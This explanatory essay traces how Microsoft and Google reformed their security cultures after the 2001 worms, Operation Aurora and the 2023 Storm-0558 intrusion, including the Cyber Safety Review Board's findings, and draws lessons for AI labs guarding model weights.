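# How Microsoft and Google rebuilt their security cultures after major compromises, and what AI labs can use

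## The three programmes and what set them off

Three times since 2001, Microsoft or Google has suffered a serious security failure and then tried to change how its engineers treat security. Microsoft began Trustworthy Computing in January 2002, after self-spreading programs had overrun its web server software the previous summer. Google began BeyondCorp after December 2009, when it detected a theft from its corporate systems. Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, after a China-linked group had read the email of senior US officials.

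Companies that train frontier AI models now have a similar job. They must protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without human help. In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software, which sends pages to browsers.

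The Code Red worm exploited a programming mistake called a buffer overflow. One part of IIS did not check the length of requests, so an attacker could send an over-long request that spilled into the computer's memory and ran there as a command. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch before the worm appeared. CAIDA, a research centre that measures internet traffic, dates the first version to 12 July. That version hardly spread, because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A version with properly random lists appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

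Rebooting a machine removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected within minutes. Most of the harm came from the volume of traffic. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the reported effects: the White House changed its website's address, the Pentagon briefly shut its public sites, a Treasury payments bureau disconnected itself from the internet, and FedEx delivered packages late. In August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, used the same flaw to install a back door, a hidden way in that let anyone run commands on the machine.

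Nimda followed on 18 September. CERT/CC, the internet emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that day in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) that the worm spread by email, through shared folders and through infected web pages. It also broke into IIS servers directly, through either another known flaw or the back doors that Code Red II had left. Patches for the flaws already existed. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, recorded that Nimda's probes at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

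The number of machines Nimda infected is less certain than the number for Code Red. The antivirus firm Trend Micro estimated about 180,000 within days, according to eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*. Staniford and colleagues confirmed 63,000 Nimda-infected machines attacking a single laboratory over several months, and warned that their method probably missed some.

Many machines fell even though patches existed, because customers had to install the patches themselves. In a joint statement with the US government, *Government and Industry Groups Warn "Code Red" Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001), Microsoft told users that there was "no MASTER SWITCH to turn off the Code Red worm" and that the only real solution was to fix the flaw themselves. Many had not kept up with earlier fixes either. In *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, Prettejohn (2001), a spokesman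 for the survey firm Netcraft, reported that it had tested IIS sites that handled encrypted traffic, such as online shops, and found over 60 per cent of them vulnerable in June.

Some owners did not know they had anything to patch, because Windows could install IIS along with many other components. Code Red hit machines that nobody was using as web servers. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) criticised Microsoft's default settings for this.

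Customers improved their security after the worms had hurt them. Netcraft (2001) said this happened because Code Red was too disruptive to ignore and because Microsoft had by then bundled its past fixes into one cumulative patch, so sites that dealt with Code Red also closed several other holes.

### What customers did about it

Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on what technology to buy, seldom told clients to avoid a particular product. But in September 2001 its analyst John Pescatore advised businesses hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS". Gartner reasoned that running IIS safely was expensive because a company had to update every server with every patch, and patches came out almost weekly (Webster, *Another worm, more patches*, 2001). Gartner also advised holding off on Microsoft's new .NET products that depended on IIS until Microsoft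 had "completely rewritten" the server, according to The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001). One insurance underwriter had already begun charging IIS users up to 15 per cent more.

Microsoft's spokesman, Jim Desler, called the advice extreme. He told eWeek, in *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, that security was a problem for every platform and that companies with all the recommended patches had escaped Nimda. His point about patches didn't really address Pescatore's complaint that keeping up with them cost too much.

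Fewer customers left Microsoft's web server, IIS, than the headlines suggested. In September some 150,000 IIS sites disappeared from the web, but only about 2,000 of the 80,000 internet addresses behind them came back on a competitor's server. According to Computerworld's *Survey inertia keeps Microsoft IIS sites running*, Netcraft thought most owners had probably taken their sites down or shielded them from outside traffic. *Netcraft on IIS* (Bekker, 2001) reported that 131,417 sites switched away the following month, nearly all of them to Apache, a free rival. That was only about 1.5 per cent of the sites on Microsoft's server, and Microsoft's share of all websites rose that month from 27.5 to 29 per cent.

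So Microsoft acted when its reputation and next product line were under threat, well before any collapse in its customer base. In an anniversary collection that Microsoft published in 2022, Michael Howard, one of its security engineers, similarly recalled that the worms "led some customers to rethink" their use of IIS and that he could feel a change in the company. Bill Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, announced Trustworthy Computing to all staff on 15 January 2002.

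### The intrusions of 2009 and 2023

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate infrastructure, in which intruders stole intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed the theft and reported that the campaign, now known as Operation Aurora, had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a redesign of how its staff reach internal systems.

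In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the Exchange Online mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft announced SFI that November. It expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government board of officials and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and noted that industry researchers link Storm-0558 to Aurora.

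The 2002 programme responded to a different kind of problem from the two later ones. In 2001 the flaws were in products running at customers' sites. Microsoft could write better code and ship safer default settings, but it could not install patches on customers' servers. In 2009 and 2023 the attackers were in each company's own systems, where the company controlled access and could fix flaws itself. Secure product code was only part of the defence there. It also mattered who had access to what, where the company kept its secrets, and whether anyone would detect an intruder. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, described the same shift in the Microsoft anniversary collection, saying that once a company runs software for its customers, it has to operate that software securely as well as write it securely. An AI lab that keeps its weights on its own servers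 mostly faces the later kind of problem.

### Tokens, keys and trusted networks

When an employee logs in to read email, the login system checks who they are and issues a token, a signed digital pass. The employee's browser sends the token to the mail service, which checks the signature and opens the mailbox without requiring the password again. This lets one login system work for many services.

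The signature comes from a signing key, a secret number that the login system holds. The mail service is not involved in the login, so it relies on the signature alone. Anyone who steals the key can make a token for any user the key covers without knowing that user's password. The Cyber Safety Review Board likened signing keys to a cloud company's crown jewels. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and a further flaw in Microsoft's login checks let the group use it to access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

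Phishing is a more ordinary way in. The attacker builds a fake login page, the victim types in a password and perhaps a six-digit code from a phone, and the attacker promptly enters both on the real page. Phishing-resistant login prevents this, usually with a small hardware key that the user plugs in or taps. The device ties its response to the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a response given to a fake site is useless at the real one. This kind of login doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because a thief who can forge tokens never has to log in.

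Companies long treated their internal network as a safe area with a wall around it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the result as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle" and recalled that attackers who got past Google's walls had wide access inside (Walker, 2022). Zero trust is the opposite principle, under which being inside the network gives a user or device no special trust. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* states that the network a person connects from must not determine which services they can use. The company instead judges each request by what it knows about the user and the device.

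### Security culture as a matter of decisions

Security culture here means what people in an organisation do about security when it competes with speed, features or convenience, as shown by their decisions. Agreement that security is important is a poor test of it, because almost everyone in a software company will agree. The Board similarly inferred from a series of Microsoft's "operational and strategic decisions", not from what employees believed, that the company's culture gave security too low a priority.

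One decision of this kind came in October 2001, three months before the Gates memo. The security team for .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building software, asked Howard to look at some bugs it had found. The bugs were serious enough that Howard and the team paused development, trained the engineers and sent them to look for more. They fixed what they found and added further defences. The people involved called this the .NET Security Stand Down. The pause risked delaying one of the company's most important forthcoming products, but Gartner's public warnings against parts of .NET gave the company a reason to stop.

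### Four kinds of leadership move

Leaders who want more decisions like that one can declare a priority, give it time and money, change the systems people work in, or change what they reward.

Executives can quickly and easily declare that security comes first. In a 2002 memo, which The Register printed in full, Gates told staff that when features and security conflict, "we need to choose security". Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), was blunter in *Prioritizing security above all else* that May, writing "Do security". Such a rule at least gives an engineer something to quote at a manager. The executives who launched SFI in November 2023 offered no equivalent, and Risky Business criticised them for it in *Microsoft should look to the past*. But declarations lose force when they are repeated. Cherry (2002) pointed out in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that Trustworthy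 Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it better odds because it came from the top.

Staff need time and money to follow a security directive. Microsoft planned to stop 7,000 programmers' development work in February 2002 to train them in security, according to a New York Times report summarised in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*. In 2024, the Board urged Microsoft's leaders to consider giving security repairs priority over feature work, so that the two would not compete for the same people.

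Changing the systems people work in means that safe behaviour no longer depends on each person remembering it. BeyondCorp did this on a large scale. On a smaller scale, Microsoft built defences into its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, so that developers could block whole classes of attack by switching on a few options. Such changes leave engineers' priorities as they were but remove some of the conflicts between security and convenience.

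In 2002, after the Associated Press reported that Microsoft would tie product engineers' pay to security, Schneier on Security argued that this was the best way to change the company's culture. In 2024 Nadella tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans. Microsoft's personnel chief then made security a "Core Priority" for every employee, in a memo that appears in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*.

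The two older programmes produced methods that are still in use. Microsoft dates the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its mandatory process for building security into each phase of software development, to 2004. *A new world of security* (Microsoft, 2023) presented part of SFI as the next stage of the SDL. Google published BeyondCorp in 2014, and *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) extended its ideas to the individual actions of staff and AI agents.

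| | Trustworthy Computing | BeyondCorp | Secure Future Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Code Red and Nimda, July–September 2001 | Operation Aurora, detected December 2009 | Storm-0558 intrusion, May–June 2023 |
| Leader | Bill Gates, chairman and chief software architect | David Drummond, chief legal officer, for the public disclosure; Google's security engineers for the redesign | Satya Nadella, chief executive, with Charlie Bell, head of security |
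| First action | Pause in development for security training, February 2002 | Public disclosure and first infrastructure changes, January 2010 | New engineering plan, including better protection of signing keys, November 2023 |
| Lasting product | Security Development Lifecycle | Internal access based on user and device | Security as a priority for every employee; too recent to call lasting |

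## Finding out what failed and saying so

Microsoft and Google each told the public about their intrusion within about a month of learning of it. Google then drew its own conclusions about its network, and no outside board checked them. Microsoft published an explanation it could not support, and a government board examined both the explanation and the intrusion.

### The key that should have expired

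Microsoft runs separate login systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own signing keys. A cloud company should regularly replace, or rotate, such keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had automated rotation in the system for organisations and meant to do the same in the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. In the meantime, staff rotated the consumer keys infrequently and by hand.

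In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation. It had not yet built the automatic replacement, and it had no alert to warn the responsible teams when an old key was still active. One key from 2016 was due to retire in March 2021. Microsoft delayed removing it because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system, and the key still worked in 2023.

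The stolen consumer key should have opened only consumer mail. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the failure began in September 2018, when the company started publishing the details of its consumer and enterprise keys in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Applications now had to check both that a signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft documented the second check but did not add it to the code library that developers used for checking signatures. When Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail system, moved to the shared listing in 2022, its developers assumed that the library performed both checks. As a result, Exchange Online accepted a genuine consumer signature for access to a government mailbox.

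The mail developers made an ordinary mistake about someone else's code, which happens in careful companies too. But Microsoft chose to pause key rotation, giving up a security control to avoid outages, and two years later it had put nothing in its place.

### What the State Department noticed

Storm-0558 was reading mail by 15 May 2023. It may have started earlier, but the standard logs went back only 30 days. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

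The State Department's security staff noticed first, when they saw odd activity in the mail system on 15 June. The next day, an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. According to the Board, the alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes, to detect applications behaving differently from usual. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent too, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday.

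Customers could see that log only if they paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. Microsoft switched the log on for them afterwards but could not supply records for the relevant weeks. For example, Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the attackers got into its data, but later records put the date at 6 June. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, re-created part of the attack and concluded that Storm-0558 must have left traces in the log. But the licence alone would not have been enough, because the log is huge and few organisations studied it closely.

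At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attributed the delay in offering free logs to the cost of keeping them and said, "I wish we had moved faster" (*A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). By then Microsoft had agreed to keep the logs for six months and give them to all its enterprise customers at no extra charge.

Telling the victims also went badly. Some thought Microsoft's warnings were spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password, suspected fraud, and changed the password without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him what had happened. The Board found that the FBI eventually contacted every account owner it had identified. Microsoft also named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public post, on 11 July, without warning the department.

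### Forty-six theories and no answer

Microsoft first assumed that Storm-0558 had stolen passwords or infected people's devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but found nothing useful. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the attackers' tokens were signed with its own 2016 key. The Board also says Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, and does not reconcile the two dates. On 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating.

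Disabling the key let Microsoft identify the people affected, because no legitimate system was still using it and any further use had to be hostile. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only on Exchange Online. But the cloud security company Wiz found that the key could sign tokens for many other kinds of application, well beyond what Microsoft had first reported.

It was harder to find out how the group got the key. Microsoft's staff drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider copying the key at its creation to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. They assigned a team to each hypothesis and asked it to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it today. Nine months later they had no answer, and Microsoft lacked the logs to determine when or how the key was stolen.

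The best lead came from an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile networking company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of Affirmed's engineers. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. The group captured a login token and used it to enter the network as that engineer. Between April and August 2021 the group searched internal documents for information about login systems.

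Microsoft told the Board that this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, because it knew of no other time that Storm-0558 had been in its network. That is weak evidence, because Microsoft had not noticed the 2023 intrusion until a customer called and could have missed others.

### The explanation Microsoft did not correct

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a detailed account of the theft. According to Microsoft, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. A timing bug left the key in the snapshot, and Microsoft's scans missed it. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging area on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

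In the post, Microsoft called this the most probable mechanism and admitted that there were no logs of the theft. But it also announced that the technical investigation had concluded, and said of one fault after another that it had been corrected. Readers could easily miss the caveat. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* said the key had been "accidentally lurking" in the debugging area, and later added a note about the correction. Specialists were more cautious. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but found that the post left as many questions open as it answered.

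Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Board so in November 2023 and said it had not decided when to correct the post. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice, and that it would reconsider the post once the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the near future, and it published one on 12 March, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

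Microsoft conceded in its correction that nobody had found the dump. It kept its broader theory that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account. In August 2024, the company edited another page, about the group's techniques, to give the group a new name, but left in place the September notice that its investigation was complete.

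Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material". In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), an interview, the Board's chair explained why it disagreed. Customers who hear that a company knows what went wrong will assume that it has fixed the vulnerability, but if the company does not know, the vulnerability may still be there. The Board therefore treated the post as evidence about culture as well as a communications failure. Microsoft knew about the error and that customers relied on its statements. A correction would have caused some embarrassment and taken very little engineering time.

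Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this part of the report had surprised him most. His staff had said the change of theory gave customers nothing to act on. No customer could have patched anything, but customers could have reconsidered how much to entrust to Microsoft's cloud. Smith conceded that the company had updated the post "at least one time too few".

### The case that culture was at fault

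The Board gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of its key and relied on a customer to spot the signs.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company connect to its corporate network in 2021.
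5. It left inaccurate public statements about the incident uncorrected for months.
6. In a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, hackers from another state reached corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. So much of national security, the economy and public health depends on its products that it has to meet the highest standards.

The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable, but argued that together they pointed to problems in the company's governance and culture. It also found that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys, finished the automation or set an alert for old keys. If the mail system had checked the type of key, the State and Commerce departments would have been safe. And if Microsoft had looked for tokens that did not match those its own system produced, it could probably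 have caught or stopped the group on its own.

This shows that the intrusion was preventable, but it is harder to show that the culture was bad. Almost any complicated failure looks avoidable afterwards, and a company with sound priorities can still ship a validation bug. Some of the seven grounds are also weaker than others. Microsoft's importance to the world is a reason to hold it to a higher standard, but it isn't evidence of how its staff behave. The Board's review did not cover the January 2024 intrusion.

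The paused rotation and the uncorrected post are much better evidence, because people at Microsoft had months or years to choose differently and still didn't put security or candour first. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, similarly named the company's operational and strategic decisions as a root cause, while crediting it with significant work on old technology (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

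Still, the Board does not say who stopped the rotation, what they knew about the risk or whether anyone objected. Microsoft's leaders would need to find that out, because a team that never heard about the risk needs different help from one that raised it and was overruled.

### Evidence from competitors

The Board compared Microsoft with other cloud providers to show that it could have done better. Google had redesigned its tokens after Aurora so that it could recognise the ones it had issued. Each request from Amazon's cloud customers carries a signature that authorises only that action, so a thief has no general-purpose token to reuse. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. The Board found that each practice it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider.

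All three companies compete with Microsoft for cloud customers, and the Board's footnotes cite its meetings with them as the source of these descriptions. The Board does not report testing any of the controls, and its finding does not mean that any single provider had all of them.

Eight of the twelve members who took part in the review were federal officials. The other four came from a think tank, a bank, Verizon and a non-profit security organisation. The report's list of participants does not mention recusals, but Silvers told Pell and colleagues that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering and the Board's usual deputy chair, stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft. He said "a handful" of others also stepped aside, but did not name them. Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft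 and that the Board interviewed.

Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was probably a mistake to have competitors' employees on such a board. Congressman Seth Magaziner replied that Microsoft's competitors had been recused from the findings and recommendations. Even with those recusals, the Board relied on rival companies for its view of good practice.

The damage to the Board's case is limited because the most awkward facts came from Microsoft. The footnotes cite the company as the source for the paused rotation, the missing alert and the unfinished automation. Without the competitors' evidence, the Board would have had a weaker reply to anyone who argued that no provider could have stopped the attack, but it would still have had evidence of Microsoft's decisions.

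### How Microsoft answered

The Board released its report on 2 April 2024, and Fortune (2024) called it a scathing indictment. TechTarget reported that security professionals broadly praised it. In its first statement, which GeekWire printed, Microsoft focused on well-resourced state attackers who faced no meaningful deterrence. The company also acknowledged "a need to adopt a new culture of engineering security" and promised to review the recommendations.

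By June Microsoft had stopped defending itself, and Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it accepted responsibility for every finding. By Microsoft's count, 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to it, and it would carry out all 16 along with 18 objectives of its own. It was also appointing a deputy security chief solely for acquired companies.

Smith did push back when Congressman Bennie Thompson objected that the State Department, rather than Microsoft, had found the intrusion. "That's the way it should work", Smith answered, because no single organisation can see everything. Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits. Smith was right about attacks in general, but the tokens in this case were supposed to come from Microsoft's own login system, and only Microsoft could check whether they had.

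| Recommendation | Addressed to | What the Board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | A public plan for security reform, with deadlines, from the chief executive and directors, who then hold leaders to it |
| 2 | Microsoft | Consider putting new features second until security has improved substantially |
| 3 | Microsoft and all cloud providers | Take responsibility for customers' security outcomes |
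| 4 | Cloud providers | Stop charging extra for security logs |
| 5 | Cloud providers | Log all access to signing keys, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires |
| 6 | Cloud providers | Design login systems so that one theft cannot compromise everything |
| 7 | CISA | Check each year which practices the main providers follow, and publish the results |
| 8, 25 | US standards agency (NIST) and partners | Keep the government's lists of security controls up to date with such attacks |
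| 9 | Large companies | Look for intruders in the companies they acquire |
| 10 | Cloud providers, with CISA | Agree a minimum standard for free logs, kept for at least six months |
| 11–13 | Cloud providers and standards bodies | Adopt and strengthen the technical standards for logging in |
| 14–17 | Cloud providers | Report suspected state attacks, admit what they do not know, correct errors promptly and disclose all vulnerabilities |
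| 18–20 | Cloud providers and US government | Warn victims in ways they will recognise and believe, and connect them with help |
| 21–24 | FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use | Review important services more often, take expert advice and demand better logs |

The sixth recommendation contains most of the engineering. The Board listed eight techniques and judged that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this attack:

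- keep a record of every token issued, and reject any token that is not in it
- rotate keys automatically and often, for instance monthly
- give each customer separate keys
- tie each token to one request or session
- use the same code everywhere to check tokens
- store keys in isolated systems
- link tokens in the logs to the login they came from
- put a private mark in genuine tokens, so that a forgery may stand out

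### Google's diagnosis after Aurora

Google disclosed Operation Aurora on 12 January 2010, about four weeks after detecting it. The attackers had stolen intellectual property and broken into targeted Gmail accounts. They also targeted Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley, among others. According to the history that the Board cites, only Google both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Walker, who had prosecuted technology crimes before joining Google, recalled that the other companies either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them. Google publicly described the attackers' methods and shared what it knew with the US government.

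Google told the Board that the attackers had tried to find out where companies kept the source code for account logins and which engineers worked on it. They also wanted to know how companies deployed their login systems and where they kept the keys for login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. This information would be useful to anyone planning to forge tokens.

Walker did not explain how the attackers first got in. But he described how anyone already inside had wide access, which was a weakness regardless of how they got in. Google therefore set out to limit what an intruder could reach as well as to keep intruders out. It also created Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software, and began warning users when foreign governments targeted them.

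This account deserves some caution because Walker gave it twelve years later, in a speech that also announced a Google division for government customers, and because it makes a tidy story of failure and reform. Nobody reviewed Aurora the way the Board reviewed Storm-0558. As Silvers told Pell and colleagues, no organisation existed before 2022 to study such incidents for everyone's benefit. Google's diagnosis may well have been right, but outsiders have to judge it largely by what the company built afterwards.

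After Microsoft disclosed the 2023 attack, Google's threat analysts linked "at least one entity" connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, in which attackers took secret keys used to generate the login codes of tens of millions of people. The Board reports this link cautiously in its account of the facts, but its conclusions are firmer and treat Aurora and RSA as earlier attempts by the same attacker. Alperovitch was just as firm in a statement quoted by The Record. Microsoft, however, regards Storm-0558 as a distinct group that overlaps only minimally with other Chinese groups it tracks.

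The criticism of Microsoft does not depend on the link. By 2023, Aurora had been public for 13 years and the RSA theft for 12, so every large provider had reason to expect that someone would try to steal its keys.

### Questions to answer before designing a programme

Leaders will want to announce a programme quickly, often before the investigators have finished. They should first get written answers to these questions, with the unknowns marked as unknown:

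- **How did the attackers get in, and what is the evidence?** If the investigators have only a theory, the programme has to cover the other plausible routes as well.
- **Would the company have noticed without help?** The answer depends on whether it holds logs for the whole time the attackers might have been inside, and whether anyone reads them.
- **What could the attackers have reached?** This is usually more than they took, and the repairs should match the larger figure.
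- **Which failures were mistakes, and which were decisions?** Better tools and checks can prevent many mistakes. For a decision, leaders need to know who made it, what the company gained and who was supposed to revisit it.
- **Had another company already solved the problem?** Competitors may be willing to describe their controls, but someone should test whether those controls work as described.
- **Who can correct the public account?** That person needs the authority to publish a correction while the investigation is still running.

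## Making room for security work

Once a company knows what failed, the repairs usually fall to the engineers whom managers want working on the next release. To free them, Microsoft stopped feature work in one product group after another in 2002. In 2024 it instead told all staff to put security first but kept building products.

### Security work before the memo

Windows had only a tiny security team before 2002. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described it as a central consultancy that offered product groups training, tools and testing. Steve Lipner, who took over the initiative in 2001, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that its first two or three members were supposed to review all the code in Windows, find the security bugs and report them for others to fix. He called this "completely naive".

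The team then turned to helping product groups review their own work. In the Microsoft anniversary collection, Howard recalled that this went well but could not scale. Close to 9,000 people contributed to Windows, and he and his colleague David LeBlanc kept answering the same questions about code. They wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to cover the basics and free their time for harder problems. More hiring would not have solved this. David Weston, who started out testing Windows for weaknesses, wrote in the same collection that he had once thought a company could keep hiring security engineers until security improved, but learned that there would never be enough.

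Advice also came without time for a product team to act on it. Brian Valentine, who ran Windows, told developers in October 2002 that security had not been a primary concern in earlier versions of Windows Server (Migliore, 2002, *Microsoft Says Security Emphasis is Paradigm Shift*).

The .NET team did get that time, in its stand-down of late 2001. Lipner told Stevenson in a September 2002 interview for CODE Magazine that the team had between one and two thousand people and worked only on security until it thought the product was safe enough to ship.

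Lipner's group couldn't think of anything better for Windows, so it drew up a similar plan that December. It is unclear how firmly anyone approved it. Lipner told Stevenson that fairly senior managers had agreed to the plan, but years later he told Infosecurity Magazine that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no" by the time Windows development stopped.

The same month, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of the book. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. A few days later Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, told Howard about the company-wide programme he had been planning. By the time Gates wrote to staff in January, one team had shown that a halt could work and another had a schedule for a much bigger one. Gates was backing an existing plan, which is easier than ordering people to come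 up with one.

### The memo's rule

Steve Ballmer was chief executive when the memo went out, though the Cyber Safety Review Board later mistakenly gave Gates that title.

Gates applied his rule that security comes before features to every stage of development and every kind of software. In the full text, which appears in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he told staff that the Visual Studio .NET team had carried out a security review in December, and promised equally intensive reviews in Windows and throughout the company.

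Gates's example of good practice was less persuasive. He praised a change to Outlook, Microsoft's email program, that blocked viruses sent by email, but The Register wrote that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make it.

People usually describe Trustworthy Computing as having four pillars, but Gates listed only three aims in the memo: availability, security and privacy. The four pillars came from Mundie. Gates defined them in an email to customers in July 2002, which a recipient forwarded to the mailing list of KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' group:

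- **Reliability:** a system is there when people need it and performs as they expect.
- **Security:** it withstands attack and protects its data.
- **Privacy:** people control the data about themselves.
- **Business integrity:** companies deal with customers' problems responsibly and openly.

The rule settled conflicts between security and features, but not conflicts between security and reliability. In his 2002 memo, Gates wanted both and did not say which came first. The two conflicted in 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage.

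### The Windows stand-down

Training took up the last week of January. About four people taught 8,500 employees, filling a 950-seat room ten times, with separate courses for developers, testers and program managers, who design the features. On 1 February the Windows division stopped its other work. Program managers reviewed their specifications, developers reviewed their code, and testers reviewed their test plans (Cherry, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, 2002). More than 70 teams submitted plans for securing their parts of Windows, and each team had to state how it would know when it had finished (Lemos, *Microsoft developers feel Windows pain*, 2002).

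The teams began with threat models, working out how someone might attack each component and checking whether Windows had a defence. They then used the models to decide which code to examine first, based on how exposed it was and how much harm a flaw could do. Sample code went to the top of the list because outside developers copy it into their own programs, flaws included, even though it does not run as part of Windows. Gates reported in *Gates Memo*, a January 2003 email to customers, that this kind of analysis had turned up half of all the bugs found during the halt.

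Developers also had to sign off on their code in a database that covered every file in Windows. Lipner said in MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) that if a flaw was found later, Microsoft could go back and ask why it had occurred.

The halt also changed how teams argued about features. Microsoft used to switch a feature on by default if any customer might want it. Now, Howard told Lemos, program managers had to say whether 90 per cent of their users used the feature, and if not, they needed a good reason to switch it on. They also had to plan how to phase out old components that Windows kept only for compatibility.

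The results showed up in Windows Server 2003. According to Microsoft (2003), the company switched off or restricted more than 20 services by default, including IIS, the web server that Code Red had attacked. It removed one networking feature because servers did not need it. The team wanted to remove some other old features too, but customers still depended on them, so it switched them off by default and warned that it would remove them in a later version.

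Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the halt was chaotic, which people don't talk about. The organisers were one step ahead of the developers throughout, and their threat modelling methods were "immature and pretty awful". He thought one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn every developer into a penetration tester, because most developers are not good at attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

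By the end of March the teams had changed some designs and started fixing the flaws they had found. They did much of the remaining repair and testing after returning to normal development. The halt mostly gave them time to look for problems, so a company copying it would have to set aside more time for repairs.

The Visual Studio .NET, SQL Server, Exchange, Commerce Server and Office groups followed, each stopping for one to two months at different times between March and July.

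All this delayed products. In February, executives told Lemos that they had built the time into their schedules, but by March Microsoft was giving the halt as the main reason for a product delay (Directions on Microsoft, 2002). Ballmer had at least prepared people for delays by pledging to hold back a product rather than ship it with security holes.

### Conflicting figures for the halt

Microsoft has given several figures for the size of the Windows stand-down, and they differ partly because they count different things.

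Accounts differ on how long the Windows security push lasted. Gates told customers in July 2002 that Microsoft had planned for 30 days and taken nearly twice as long, and *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) also gives two months. But in January 2003 Gates wrote that it took ten weeks, and *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) put it at 10 to 12. The longer figures may include training and some work that ran over. About nine weeks passed between the start of training and the end of March 2002.

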